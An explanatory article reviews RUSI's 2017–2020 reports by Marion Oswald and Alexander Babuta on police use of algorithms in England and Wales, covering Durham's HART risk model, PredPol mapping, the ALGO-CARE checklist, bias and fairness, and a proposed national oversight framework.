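# Marion Oswald and Alexander Babuta's RUSI reports on algorithms in policing, 2017–2020

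## Police algorithms in England and Wales before the joint reports, 2017

In 2017 Marion Oswald, a legal academic, directed the Centre for Information Rights at the University of Winchester, and Alexander Babuta was a research analyst at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence and security think tank. Between 2017 and 2020 RUSI published four papers on how police in England and Wales use data and algorithms. Babuta wrote the first, *Big Data and Policing* (2017), alone. In September 2018 Babuta, Oswald and the lawyer Christine Rinik produced a report on machine learning algorithms, which are programs that learn from past data how to sort cases or make predictions. Oswald and Babuta then wrote two papers for the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, one on bias (September 2019) and one on a national policy framework (February 2020).

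The papers mostly cover two uses of data. Predictive mapping software uses past crime records to forecast where crime is likely to occur, so that commanders can send patrols there. Individual risk assessment gives a person a score, or places them in a group, based on how likely they are to offend or become a victim.

PredPol, an American commercial product, is a typical mapping tool. It needs the type, place, and date and time of each recorded crime. The program uses several years of records to estimate the background level of crime in each area, then raises the forecast around recent crimes using a model that seismologists developed for earthquake aftershocks. For each shift, it marks the 500-by-500-foot squares on a map where crime is most likely. The aftershock idea has some basis in how burglars behave. Kate Bowers, a professor of crime science at University College London, told MPs in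 December 2017 that a burglary considerably raises the risk for homes within about 400 metres for a short time, perhaps two weeks, according to UK Parliament's transcript.

Police forces in England and Wales decided locally whether to use algorithms. There are 43 territorial forces, each under its own chief officer, and since 2012 most have also had an elected police and crime commissioner who controls the budget. National bodies can recommend technology, but as Babuta explained, the chief constable and the commissioner decide whether to follow the advice. The Police ICT Company, founded in 2015 to encourage joint buying, estimated that forces were running more than 2,000 separate software systems, and ministers had not required them to adopt particular ones. Kent Police bought PredPol, Greater Manchester Police wrote its own mapping software, and Durham Constabulary built a risk assessment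 tool with the University of Cambridge. Few forces were using algorithms by 2017. In written evidence to a Commons committee that April, Oswald and Urwin cited a freedom of information study in which 14% of forces reported using them to analyse intelligence.

### How Durham's HART model worked

Durham's Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) is unusually well documented, largely because Sheena Urwin, the force's head of criminal justice, tested it for a master's thesis. HART forecasts whether a suspect in police custody will offend over the next two years, and how seriously. "High risk" means a new serious offence, such as murder, grievous bodily harm, robbery, or a sexual or firearms offence. "Moderate risk" means only less serious offending, and "low risk" means no new offence.

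HART uses a random forest. As Urwin explained in *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers* (2016), its designers built 509 decision trees from about 104,000 custody events between 2008 and 2012, for which the force already knew what had happened next. Each tree was built from a different random selection of cases and predictors. A decision tree sorts a case by a series of splits (over or under a certain age, more or fewer than a certain number of past offences) until it reaches high, moderate or low risk. Every tree classifies a new suspect, and the most common classification becomes the forecast. Most of the 34 predictors describe past offending. The others include age, gender, postcode and the number of police intelligence reports on the person, regardless of their content.

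The vote can be lopsided or very close. One suspect in Urwin's case studies received 454 votes for low risk, 37 for moderate and 18 for high. Another was rated low risk with 198 votes, against 196 for moderate and 115 for high.

Durham used the forecast to help choose people for Checkpoint, a scheme that defers prosecution and offers help meant to stop reoffending. Suspects in the moderate group were eligible. According to the Law Gazette, Durham chose this group because there is no point in offering the programme to someone who would not reoffend anyway, and giving a second chance to a person who goes on to rape or murder would be a disaster. Urwin told MPs that HART did not decide who got bail, and that custody officers sometimes went against its forecast.

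A random forest lets its builder weight some errors more heavily than others. Durham considered the worst error to be a forecast of low risk for someone who then commits a serious offence, because that error has a victim. A mistaken forecast of high risk uses police time and may keep the suspect off Checkpoint. Urwin then ran HART on 14,882 custody events from 2013 that had not been used to build it, and compared the forecasts with what happened over the next two years.

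| HART's forecast | Serious offence | Less serious offence only | No offence | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6.3% | 10.0% | 2.2% | 18.5% |
| Moderate | 4.9% | 32.5% | 13.6% | 51.0% |
| Low | 0.7% | 5.8% | 24.0% | 30.5% |

HART was right in 62.8% of cases, down from the 68.5% its designers had estimated while building it. Forecasting moderate risk for everyone would have been right in 48%. The weighting succeeded in limiting the worst error, a low-risk forecast followed by a serious offence, to only 108 cases, but it also led to many false high-risk forecasts, and only 33.8% of high-risk forecasts came true. It did less to keep people who went on to commit serious offences out of the moderate group, which was eligible for Checkpoint. About 41% of the cases that ended in a serious offence were in that group, and they made up roughly one in ten moderate forecasts.

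The table also corrects Babuta's claim in *Big Data and Policing*, based on a BBC report, that HART predicted low-risk individuals with 98% accuracy and high-risk individuals with 88%. Those figures match the results of subtracting two error rates in Urwin's thesis from 100%. About 98% of people in the low-risk group did not go on to commit a serious offence, and about 88% of people in the high-risk group went on to commit an offence of some kind. Under HART's definitions, 78.6% of low-risk forecasts and 33.8% of high-risk forecasts were accurate.

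"Offence" in these figures means an arrest in Durham. The suspect with 454 low votes counts as a dangerous error because of a later arrest for rape, though the police took no further action. The suspect with the two-vote margin also counts as one, because of charges that ended in acquittal.

This makes the objection to postcodes harder to dismiss. If police concentrate on a neighbourhood, they will arrest more people there, and a model trained on arrests will rate its residents as riskier, which may draw the police back. Urwin raised this problem in the thesis. Fair Trials, a criminal justice campaign group, added that Durham had paid the data company Experian for postcode profiles. ITPro's *Durham police look to AI for custody judgements* quotes parliamentary evidence in which HART's creators answered that a postcode has no direct effect on the result because it works only in combination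 with the other predictors. But that is true of any predictor in a random forest, and combinations of predictors can also produce biased results. Urwin gave a better answer, which was that the force can remove any variable but loses accuracy by doing so, and that inaccurate forecasts also harm people. The strength of that answer depends on how much accuracy the postcode adds.

HART is fairly compared with custody officers, who were already making these judgements. Durham asked officers to record their own forecasts without seeing HART's. Oswald, Grace and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models*, reported that 61.4% of the officers' forecasts were "moderate" and that officers' forecasts matched HART's 55.5% of the time. Officers avoided the low and high risk groups, especially the high group. In an early sample of 888 cases in Urwin's thesis, HART put 15% of suspects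 in the high group, while officers put 6% in it.

Thompson reported in *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending* (2022) that HART had been correct 53.8% of the time and custody officers 52.2%, for people in custody between September 2016 and October 2017. HART's advantage was very small, and its accuracy was well below the 62.8% from the 2013 data. Durham had already stopped using HART in September 2020, citing the resources needed to keep refreshing the model and to meet legal and ethical requirements.

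### ALGO-CARE and "experimental" proportionality

Oswald wrote the article on HART with the lawyer Jamie Grace, Urwin and Geoffrey Barnes, the Cambridge criminologist who built the model. They posted it online in September 2017, and a law journal published it the next year. The article contains ALGO-CARE, a checklist for police forces considering an algorithm.

| Letter | Main questions for the force |
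|---|---|
| Advisory | Does a human officer keep real discretion over the decision? |
| Lawful | What policing purpose justifies the tool? Is the intrusion on privacy necessary and proportionate, and did the force obtain the data lawfully? |
| Granular | Is the output detailed enough for its purpose? Are the data sound, and does the tool avoid broad-brush groupings? |
| Ownership | Who owns the algorithm and the data? Can the force inspect and change the source code? |
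| Challengeable | How will the force audit the tool for bias? How will people learn that it played a part in their case? |
| Accurate | Can the force re-check accuracy at intervals and justify the rate of each kind of error? |
| Responsible | Is the tool fair, ethical, in the public interest and as transparent as its use allows? |
| Explainable | Can the force say how each factor affects the result, and call on a data scientist to explain it as an expert witness would? |

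"Advisory" comes first because English public law requires an official who has discretion to exercise it, and an officer who simply adopts the computer's answer has arguably failed to do so. Oswald and Urwin wanted officers to be able to override a forecast in practice as well as in theory, and to document their reasons fully when they did.

HART does not easily meet the "explainable" standard in ALGO-CARE. The model contains over 4.2 million decision points, and Urwin told MPs that giving a suspect all of them would explain nothing. Urwin thought a suspect might care more about what information the model had used. That is sensible, but it would not tell suspects why they were placed in the high-risk group.

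The checklist is more practical and specific than most statements of principle from the period. But it has no pass mark, and the police force answers the questions itself. Two of its four authors had also built or run the tool used as its case study. Oswald and Urwin seem to have recognised these weaknesses, since they suggested in evidence to Parliament that the College of Policing, which sets police training and standards, should write national guidance and that the police inspectorate should oversee it.

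Proportionality is the harder legal problem, because a force must show that any intrusion on someone's privacy is proportionate to a legitimate aim, yet much of the evidence that a new tool works comes from using it. Oswald and colleagues proposed an "experimental" form of proportionality, under which a public body could use an unproven algorithm for a limited time and under controls. They wanted to exclude some decisions from these experiments, including those that may affect the right to life or the fundamentals of a fair trial.

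The proposal is attractive because demanding proof in advance would favour whatever officers already do, however badly they do it. Its weakness is that the suspects in the trial bear the risk. Urwin accepted before MPs that, during the experiment, some people who might have suited Checkpoint could miss out and go through the criminal justice system. Somebody must also enforce any time limit. Durham began comparing officers with the model in September 2016, and the results reached the press in January 2022. The 2018 report covered rules for running trials, among other subjects.

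### *Big Data and Policing*

Babuta's paper came out in the same month as the HART article but dealt with a quite different subject, what the police wanted from technology. Babuta interviewed 25 serving officers and staff from four forces and five experts from the technology sector and universities, mostly in April and May 2017. A half-day workshop followed, with people from five forces, the Home Office, the College of Policing and academia. Babuta lists no defence lawyers or civil liberties groups among the participants, and thanks Unisys, a technology company, for helping to make the research possible.

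The interviewees mostly described problems with basic data systems. Officers typed the same data into several systems that could not exchange it. A shooting might be recorded under "shoot", "fire" or "discharge", so an investigator searching for firearms offences had to guess every synonym. Analysts said they spent at least half their time cleaning data. A superintendent complained of "shed loads of data" that the force used once and never looked at again. Babuta concluded that forces were several years away from using big data technology effectively.

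Even so, one of Babuta's main recommendations was that forces should prioritise exploring predictive mapping. The strongest British evidence was a 2014 review by Kent Police, which found that 11% of PredPol's boxes correctly predicted crime. This made the software about ten times as accurate as random patrolling and more than twice as accurate as boxes drawn from intelligence. But officers had visited only 25% of the boxes. Nobody had explained the software to them properly, and most ignored it. The review is therefore evidence that PredPol could forecast crime, but it is little evidence about whether crime fell. Babuta relied on American police departments for evidence of a fall, including a 14% year-on-year drop in burglaries in Santa Cruz, but that comparison cannot separate the software's effect from the effect of anything else that changed. Bowers, whose 2004 research helped to start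 the field, made a more restrained claim to MPs, saying that her team's algorithm could "modestly improve" predictive accuracy.

Babuta recommended that tools for assessing individuals use national data. HART used only Durham's records, so a repeat offender who had just moved into the county would look harmless. Babuta also warned that a model trained on biased policing would reproduce the bias, and suggested that probation services or the courts might be better placed than the police to run such assessments. National data would help in assessing newcomers, but it would not correct biased records and might spread one force's habits to others.

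Babuta also recommended a national procurement strategy, so that forces would stop buying incompatible systems, and a clear national decision-making framework for the ethical use of big data, "as a matter of urgency". He found the government's existing Data Science Ethical Framework "short and deficient" and thought ALGO-CARE more coherent. But he stated that legal and ethical constraints were not the paper's main focus, and he treated them briefly, mainly as questions of privacy. Predictive mapping is easy to defend on privacy grounds because it needs no personal information. People living in the areas it flags might disagree, since they get the extra patrols whether or not the software uses their personal information. Babuta and Oswald addressed bias directly in their 2019 paper.

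The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners' *Response to RUSI Report, 'Big Data and Policing'* (2017) dealt with IT systems and purchasing. In it, Paddy Tipping, commissioner for Nottinghamshire, welcomed the call for compatible systems and pointed to £11 million for national IT projects that year. Katy Bourne, commissioner for Sussex and chair of the Police ICT Company, described the company's work on common standards and better buying. Neither mentioned predictive mapping or the ethical framework. That December, Urwin and Bowers both told MPs that the government urgently needed to set up a regulatory body for police algorithms.

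## The 2018 and 2019 reports on trials, transparency and bias

Durham had tested its algorithm on real suspects without any national rules for doing so. Babuta, Oswald and Rinik tried to work out what such rules should be in RUSI's *Machine Learning Algorithms and Police Decision-Making*, published on 21 September 2018. They focused on predictions about individuals. Much of their material came from a half-day conference and focus groups at RUSI in May 2018 with officials, police, other criminal justice practitioners, academics, lawyers and companies. These discussions were a reasonable way to find out what rules people in the field wanted, but could not show whether any particular tool worked.

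### Rules for trials

The police have a duty to prevent crime, arrest offenders and protect victims, so they are arguably obliged to try new methods that might help, as Lander (2018) reported in *Police machine learning may have ‘unintended consequences that are difficult to anticipate’*. But according to RUSI's summary, there was little evidence on whether the tools worked, whether they were good value for money or how they affected people's rights. There was also little research on how a forecast changes an officer's decision. Forces could get most of this evidence only by trying the tools, and nobody had told them how to run a lawful trial.

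Babuta told Wired, in *AI is invading UK policing, but there's little proof it's useful* (2018), that existing trials "don't appear to be evaluated in a very transparent way". He also told the BBC, in *Police officers raise concerns about 'biased' AI data*, that forces without clear guidance would be reluctant to innovate. Both can be true, because a lack of rules may deter cautious forces from running trials without stopping confident forces from running poor ones.

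The report makes eleven recommendations, and the University of Winchester's press release describes several that would have given national bodies new duties. The Home Office would write codes of practice for limited trials in live policing, including instructions on fairness and proportionality. Independent evaluators would then assess each trial before the force used the tool widely. Their assessment would partly supply the outside check missing from Oswald and colleagues' "experimental" proportionality.

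The College of Policing would add guidance on algorithms to Authorised Professional Practice, its official guidance for officers. The guidance would cover how to tell people about predictions made about them, since they can hardly challenge a prediction they don't know about. It would also give officers a process for resolving disagreements with the algorithm, which Durham's experience with HART suggested would be routine. Without an agreed process, an officer who overrules a high-risk forecast may take all the blame if the person goes on to offend, so it is safest for officers to agree with the algorithm.

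Her Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire and Rescue Services (HMICFRS), which inspects police forces, would check whether forces followed the guidance, so that they answered to an outside body for how they developed their tools. Its published findings would have put pressure on forces, but it cannot order a chief constable to act on them. The College would also consider a course teaching officers to interpret a forecast, including its potential for bias, and to combine it with their own expertise.

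Babuta, Oswald and Rinik's most demanding recommendation concerned transparency. They wanted criminal justice bodies to use machine learning only if someone could examine a prediction afterwards and establish which factors had influenced it and how the model had produced it. Police contracts would include this requirement and oblige the supplier to provide an expert witness if a case needed one. *Why the police should use machine learning*, published in The Conversation in 2019, summarised the difficulty as non-experts struggling to understand how complex statistical models produce their results. The contract is the right place to require access, because a force that has already bought a closed product has little leverage to demand it.

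It is less clear what would count as taking a prediction apart. HART could arguably pass that test although, as Urwin had told MPs, its full workings would explain nothing to a suspect. The expert witness may therefore be the more useful half of the proposal, since a court can ask a person to explain the answer in plain language and can question it.

RUSI also recommended that local ethics boards of practitioners and academics examine each algorithm, arguing that the legal and ethical problems depend heavily on context. The summary does not reserve places on these boards for local residents. A national working group drawn from policing, computer science, law and ethics would share experience between forces and consider how to choose data for building and testing models.

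*Shaping the state of machine learning algorithms within policing* (Terzis, Oswald and Rinik, 2019) describes a follow-up workshop in June 2019, where some practical obstacles emerged. Police technology funding tended to come one year at a time, which suits buying equipment better than running a trial, particularly if the tool forecasts offending over two years. The report called for a new code of practice and an independent authority to oversee the use of algorithms. It also noted that plenty of relevant law already existed, but the problem was that this law was varied and not specific enough.

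The workshop also heard from Chief Superintendent David Powell of Hampshire Constabulary and Bogdan Mecu of the consultancy Deloitte, who presented an early model for forecasting which domestic abuse perpetrators would be dangerous. Officers already assessed these cases with a standard questionnaire called DASH. The presenters considered it unreliable and said that it had no independent peer-reviewed evidence behind it and wrongly rated too many cases as high risk. Even a flawed new tool can improve on such a questionnaire, which gives a force a reason to experiment. Participants therefore thought that a force should compare any new tool with its existing practice when deciding whether the intrusion was necessary and proportionate.

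### Whether the tools work

The government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) then commissioned RUSI to study bias in police algorithms, as background for a planned code of practice. *Data Analytics and Algorithmic Bias in Policing* (2019) drew on interviews with 13 people from law enforcement and five academics and legal experts. Babuta and Oswald also held two roundtables in July 2019, one with 16 people from police technology companies and the other with 27 from police forces, civil society, government, universities and the law. They aimed to identify gaps in the existing rules and left solutions to a second paper. Oswald also chaired the ethics committee advising West Midlands Police, which was developing its own system for assessing offenders.

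Few forces had such systems. In Avon and Somerset, neighbourhood officers could look up a risk profile of every offender registered in the area on a mobile app, and the force recalculated the profiles daily. One officer called the national picture a "patchwork quilt", with different standards in different places.

Babuta and Oswald began by asking whether the tools worked. This mattered legally as well as practically, because a force must be able to show that an intrusive tool is necessary for a policing purpose, which is difficult if the tool is inaccurate or achieves nothing.

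Babuta and Oswald found the evidence stronger for predictive mapping. Studies of "hotspot" policing, in which commanders concentrate patrols in small high-crime areas, had found that crime fell both in those areas and in the surrounding streets. In field trials, including Kent's, mapping software had predicted the location of crime about twice as well as analysts. They concluded from this research that the software could reduce crime overall.

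This is a bit too generous. Patrolling hotspots can reduce crime, and software may find hotspots better than analysts do, but a force gains nothing if its officers ignore the map, as most did in Kent. Wilding and Burgess report in *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn’t be trusted* (2026) that Kent Police later cancelled its PredPol contract and said it had been "challenging" to show that the software reduced crime.

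There is also evidence that the forecasts themselves can be inaccurate. Hackernoon's *It turns out that predictive policing software is pretty terrible* covers an analysis of 23,631 predictions that PredPol, since renamed Geolitica, made for the police in Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018. Fewer than 100 of them, or less than half a percent, matched a crime of the predicted type that was later reported. The analysts used only places that the police had not patrolled, so patrols could not have prevented the predicted crimes. The analysis covers only one American town, and judging the software fairly would require knowing how well human analysts did at the same task. Still, it is hard to see how a patrol commander could use predictions with such a low success rate.

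The evidence on individual risk assessment was more mixed. Research going back more than 60 years had generally found that statistical forecasts beat unstructured professional judgement under controlled conditions. But there was little research on the algorithms British forces were using, and experts disagreed about how far any statistical forecast can be applied to one person. Knowing that 30% of a group will reoffend is useful for planning services for the group, but not for identifying which members will reoffend.

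Rare offences are especially hard to predict. In an invented example, 20 people out of 1,000 will commit a serious offence, and a tool correctly classifies about 90% of those who will offend and 90% of those who will not.

| Invented example | Flagged as high risk | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will offend | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Will not offend | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 116 | 884 | 1,000 |

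The tool is right about 900 people, so the force can truthfully advertise it as 90% accurate. But only 18 of the 116 people it flags, about 16%, will offend. The other 98 are flagged because the tool is wrong about 10% of the much larger group who will not offend. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here, because a tool that flagged nobody would be 98% accurate.

Real figures can be just as confusing. Avon and Somerset Police gave Wilding and Burgess performance data from 2017 to 2024 for 13 of its models, and the auditing firm Eticas reviewed the data. For more than three years, fewer than one in ten people flagged by a burglary model appeared to offend afterwards. The force said it had never deployed that model. About three in four people flagged by the model in its offender management app did offend, but that model identified only one in three of the people who offended. A force could call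 this model good or bad depending on which figure it chose to publish.

Futurism reported on another British system, designed to predict a person's first serious offence with a gun or knife. Early tests had put its performance in the high 70s, but it turned out to predict such violence less than 20% of the time, and the police stopped developing it.

Babuta and Oswald also pointed out that acting on a prediction can hide whether it was correct. If a force flags someone, offers help and then sees no offence, the help may have worked, or the person may not have offended anyway. They concluded that there was "no way to test the accuracy" of the prediction in such cases. That is true for one individual, but a force can still test the tool across many people. It can run the model on records from before anyone used it, as Durham did, or use it for a while without showing officers the scores. It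 can also offer help to a random half of those flagged and compare the two halves, although withholding help from people it believes are dangerous would be hard to defend.

### How bias enters a project

Babuta and Oswald used "bias" to cover three problems:

- A process or outcome is systematically less favourable to people in some group, without justification. The law need not protect the group, which could simply be people whom a model has sorted together.
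- The police discriminate, directly or indirectly, on the basis of a characteristic such as race, sex or age that the Equality Act 2010 protects, or breach the ban on discrimination in the European Convention on Human Rights.
- The decision is skewed or appears to be, for example because the officer had in practice made up their mind beforehand.

Oswald and Babuta looked for bias at every stage of a project, from choosing a problem to using the finished tool, because an officer with perfect data can still prejudge a case. CDEI (2021) later organised its guidance around similar stages.

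It matters which crimes a force chooses to predict. Critics had accused predictive tools of concentrating on minor "nuisance" crime and on poor neighbourhoods. One academic told Babuta and Oswald that if the police associate "gangs" with a single demographic, their data will reflect that idea. The Metropolitan Police already faced this kind of criticism over its Gangs Matrix, a database of suspected gang members that Amnesty International had called racially discriminatory. Funding could also distort the choice, because police budgets had fallen since 2010 but special funds were available for digital projects. This gave forces an incentive to describe their problems as ones that technology could solve.

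The main worry at the design stage was the data. One officer said that police are more likely to stop and search young black men than young white men purely because of human bias, which then passes into the datasets and the results. Another thought that the feedback loop Urwin had raised in the HART thesis could arise without anyone being prejudiced. The loop is probably strongest for offences that police discover themselves, such as drug possession, and weaker for burglary, which victims usually report wherever they live.

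Deleting race from the data does not solve the problem, because postcode or the number of past searches can act as a proxy for it. People in disadvantaged areas also tend to use public services more, so the police may hold more data about them, which can raise their scores. But men do commit more violent crime than women, and offending peaks in the teenage years, so a model that ignored sex and age would lose useful information. Someone bringing a legal claim of discrimination has to show less favourable treatment, which may be complicated when the complaint is about not receiving something, such as a place on Durham's Checkpoint scheme.

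Testing can make a tool look better than it is. Models usually perform worse on new cases than on the data their designers used, and a good overall figure can hide a high rate of false alarms for one group. If a company keeps its training data secret, the force may have to test for bias with new data of its own. One officer questioned whether forces should buy in this work at all, asking "Why are we outsourcing analysts?" when they would never outsource arrests.

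Even with full access, a force has to decide what counts as a fair result. At the 2019 workshop, Reuben Binns of the University of Oxford explained several definitions of fairness that computer scientists use. One requires a tool to make errors at the same rate for different groups. Another, called calibration, requires a given score to mean the same probability of offending in every group.

These definitions generally conflict when groups offend at different rates. Suppose the police apply the invented tool above to a second group of 1,000 people, of whom 100 will offend. It correctly flags 90 of them and wrongly flags 90 people who will not offend. Its error rates are the same as before, but half of the people flagged in this group will offend, compared with 16% in the first. If the designers adjusted the tool so that the same share of flagged people offended in both groups, the error rates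 would no longer match. Terzis and colleagues reasonably wanted lawyers and computer scientists to work together more on what fairness means, because statistics cannot settle which kind of unfairness is worse. And if the second group's higher rate partly reflects heavier policing, a tool can meet either definition on paper even though the records behind it are wrong.

When officers start using a tool, they risk automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's output and discount other relevant information. Two of the officers Babuta and Oswald interviewed had different views of the human judgement that is supposed to prevent this. One said, "Officers often disagree with the algorithm. I'd expect and welcome that challenge." This officer started to worry when the challenges stopped. The other said that "professional judgement might just be another word for bias", because bias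 can enter every decision about an outcome.

Both officers have a point, so telling officers to use their discretion is not enough. Babuta and Oswald recommended training on cognitive bias and fair decision-making. A force could also record each time an officer overrules the tool, then check whether the officer was right and whether the overrides favour some groups over others.

They raised two further problems with scores in daily use. A model may include only information that suggests risk and leave out information that suggests lower risk, such as a stable job. A "low-risk" label may also lead others to assume that someone needs no help, even if they have specific needs that could lead them to reoffend.

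### Whether police should use the tools at all

The human rights group Liberty had already concluded that they should not. Its report *Policing by machine* (February 2019) used 90 freedom of information requests to identify 14 forces that were using, had used or planned to use predictive programs. Most of the programs were for mapping. Liberty named only Avon and Somerset, Durham and West Midlands as having individual risk assessment programs.

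Liberty argued that police records give a misleading picture of crime because of biased policing, and that software built on them sends officers back to over-policed areas while appearing neutral. It said the public could not challenge the results because even the police did not understand how the programs reached them. Liberty wanted forces to stop using both mapping and individual risk assessment or, if they refused, at least to disclose what they were using and tell the people affected.

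Liberty doubted that human oversight would help much. In a passage quoted in Statewatch's *Liberty calls for ban on 'predictive policing'*, it argued that an officer may hesitate to overrule a high-risk score in case the person commits a crime and the officer is blamed. This is plausible, but staff can also ignore a tool. The Bristol official who had led a joint council and police data project told Wilding and Burgess that staff had not relied on its risk scores because they did not understand or value them. The 2018 report had called for research on how algorithms affect officers' decisions, and Babuta (2023) later studied how one of the UK's largest forces put a data-driven offender management system into practice.

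Liberty's requests were good evidence of which forces had programs. Its claim that the programs were discriminatory relied mainly on reasoning about their input data. Cross, writing in the Law Gazette, thought the picture "not quite as alarming as it first appears" and objected to the Guardian's view that criminal justice should never trust machines. Under a ban, officers would still make the same decisions from the same records, with whatever biases they already had. That weakens the case for banning a tool only if the tool has beaten officers' judgement in a fair trial.

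Babuta and Oswald came closer to Liberty's position than one might expect from their commission. They warned that treating bias as a data problem to be "fixed" could distract from the question of whether police should use a predictive system in a particular context at all. They also asked whether efficiency could justify an algorithm that a force would not need if it had more staff. But they did not pursue these questions very far. They started from the premise that police must direct limited resources to the people and places at greatest risk, and did not assess the merits of that approach.

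They also excluded the legal basis for police algorithms and the possible need for new legislation, while calling these "crucial issues". The exclusion matters because a code of practice can set out how a force should test a tool but cannot give the force a legal power it lacks. The exclusion also leaves out arguments in the police's favour, including the state's duty under human rights law to protect life, which might sometimes support using a tool that identifies people in danger.

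Their interviewees mostly wanted clearer national guidance and leadership. Babuta and Oswald therefore asked for CDEI's planned code to set out a standard process for developing, testing and monitoring algorithms, with independent ethical review before a force deployed one. They also wanted it to specify who would scrutinise forces and enforce the rules, naming the College of Policing, HMICFRS, the Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the chief officers of UK forces.

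## The 2020 proposal for a national policy framework

Babuta and Oswald proposed such a process in their second paper for CDEI, RUSI's *Data Analytics and Algorithms in Policing in England and Wales*, published on 23 February 2020. CDEI was reviewing bias in algorithms across policing, recruitment, financial services and local government, and it wanted the research to inform that review and a draft framework for the police. Sixty-nine people took part in interviews, focus groups and roundtables, including senior officers, government officials, regulators, lawyers, academics and members of civil society organisations.

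The paper covers advanced algorithms that police use to draw insights from data, make predictions or inform operational decisions. It leaves out facial recognition, fingerprint matching, DNA analysis, covert surveillance and the extraction of data from phones and computers. Babuta and Oswald noted that many of the issues would matter for the excluded technologies too, because they came from general data protection and human rights law.

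### What was going wrong

Every police officer Oswald and Babuta interviewed named austerity as the main reason for developing new data tools, according to Computer Weekly's *Police algorithms need national guidance 'as a matter of urgency'*. Forces also had far more data to handle and were under pressure to prevent crime as well as respond to it. Yet they often lacked evidence that a tool's benefits would justify its cost. Many analysed their data first and chose a purpose once they had found something. This is a normal way to begin research but a poor basis for a police project, because anyone who searches a large database for long enough will find patterns, and a force is supposed to know why it needs people's personal data before it uses them.

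Babuta and Oswald also found that people often misunderstood claims of "predictive accuracy", as Police Professional's *‘Ethical oversight needed’ for police data analytics* (2020) reported. Babuta had repeated one such claim in 2017, that HART was 98% accurate for low-risk people. Data scientists led most of the work, with comparatively little attention to criminological theory or the law. Such a team may build a model that forecasts arrests quite well without asking whether arrests are a good measure of harm, or what an officer should do with the forecast.

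Participants agreed that there was no official national guidance for any of this, and they wanted it urgently.

Babuta and Oswald were more cautious about racial bias than many critics of predictive policing. They found too little evidence to say how far bias occurs in practice when police in England and Wales use algorithms, or whether it results in unlawful discrimination. Analysts had found racial bias in police algorithms in the United States, but Babuta and Oswald could not say whether those findings would transfer to the UK. They recommended further research.

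They still wanted forces to track the risk of discrimination at every stage of a project, because an algorithm may copy or amplify the disparities in police records. Black people in the UK were three times as likely as white people to be arrested, according to government figures cited in Computer Weekly's *Met Police chief backs legislative framework for police tech*, so a model that learns from arrests starts with unequal data. The shortage of evidence was another reason to track the risk, because unless a force records its false alarms by ethnic group, nobody can work out later whether the tool treated one group worse. A single check at the end would also come after the force had paid for the tool and had good reason to want it to pass.

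### Necessity and police budgets

The paper's most original argument is about the link between algorithms and budget cuts. Under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the police may intrude on someone's private life only if the intrusion is necessary and proportionate to an aim such as preventing crime. British courts ask, among other things, whether a less intrusive measure could have achieved the aim.

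Babuta and Oswald suggested that in some cases an algorithmic tool arguably "would not be ‘necessary’ if the police force had the resources needed" for a non-technological response that used less personal data. Suppose a force has lost half of its offender managers, the officers who supervise repeat offenders, and wants an algorithm to decide whom the remaining officers should visit. The algorithm would process the records of thousands of people, most of whom would never get a visit. With its old staff, the force could have relied on officers who knew the offenders.

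Whether a tight budget helps the police justify the tool depends on which alternatives a court considers. If the court considers only the options open to the force, the budget helps, because a chief constable cannot hire officers with money the force does not have. If it considers what the government could have paid for, the budget is a weak excuse, because the state caused the shortage. Judges are generally reluctant to set public budgets, so the police would probably win this argument in court.

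Taken literally, the argument would also apply to almost any labour-saving use of personal data. Using more officers would not always be less intrusive either, since many people would rather have a computer read their record than have a police officer come to their door. The argument works better as a planning question, which a force can answer by writing down what the non-technological option would cost and why the force rejected it.

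### Who would do what

Babuta and Oswald proposed general principles instead of separate rules for each technology. They also proposed standard steps for testing any tool in the setting where officers would use it and checking it against legal and ethical requirements. Detailed rules for one kind of model would soon be out of date, and a supplier could avoid them by switching to another kind. The drawback of general principles is that each force must make the difficult decisions itself, such as how many false alarms are too many.

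| Who | Proposed job |
|---|---|
| Police forces | Carry out an integrated impact assessment before starting a project, name a senior responsible owner and keep the project under constant review |
| NPCC and Home Office, with input from the College of Policing | Produce national guidelines, with the impact assessment as a core requirement |
| HMICFRS | Inspect forces against the guidelines and set up an external reference group, drawing on the data protection and equality regulators |
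| NPCC and the Association of Police and Crime Commissioners | Set up a national coordinating group to keep a catalogue of police algorithms and study whether forces could share specialist lawyers |
| Forces and police and crime commissioners | Consider regional data ethics committees |
| UK Police Ethics Guidance Group | Review whether existing police ethics committees could do this work, perhaps with more training |
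| Software developers | Make products fully auditable, with features that people can interpret |

The 2018 report had also called for inspection by HMICFRS, but the 2020 paper proposed adding this to an existing programme that checks whether forces record crime properly. This would avoid setting up a new inspection, though inspectors who check crime records well may know little about statistical models. The reference group would help them with this.

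Suppose a small force called Northshire wants a tool to forecast which people will reoffend after leaving custody. It names an assistant chief constable as the senior responsible owner, so that one person answers for the project. Her team begins the integrated impact assessment before the force signs a contract. This single document covers data protection, human rights, discrimination, accuracy, effectiveness and any other legal requirements, and includes an independent ethical assessment. Northshire has to say what is wrong with its present system. If it believes offender managers are missing dangerous people, it needs evidence, and it should consider whether two more staff would solve the problem.

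Northshire has no lawyer who understands both human rights and statistics, so it asks the shared legal team, if the coordinating group has managed to create one. It also checks the national catalogue and finds that another force has built and uses a similar tool. The catalogue would be "high-level", so it might not include how well the tool works, but Northshire could ask the other force.

The company selling the software cannot use its intellectual property rights to stop examiners from inspecting it. Northshire tests the tool on old records and finds that, among people who did not reoffend, it wrongly flags 20% of black people and 12% of white people. The team traces part of the gap to a variable that counts past police stops. It removes the variable, measures how much accuracy the tool loses and records the result in the assessment.

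The regional ethics committee, which Northshire shares with its neighbours because it could not afford its own, reads all this and gives advice. The chief constable then approves a trial in one district, and the owner compares the results with those from the old system. When a housing team asks to see the scores, the owner updates the assessment. HMICFRS eventually inspects the project against the national guidelines.

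By that point Northshire would have a written record that an outsider could question, which most forces lacked in 2020. But the committee can only advise and HMICFRS can only report, so the chief constable could still go ahead with a tool that both thought was bad, unless a court or the data protection regulator found it unlawful. Participants had not agreed on whether ethical oversight should be local or national, and the paper allows for either.

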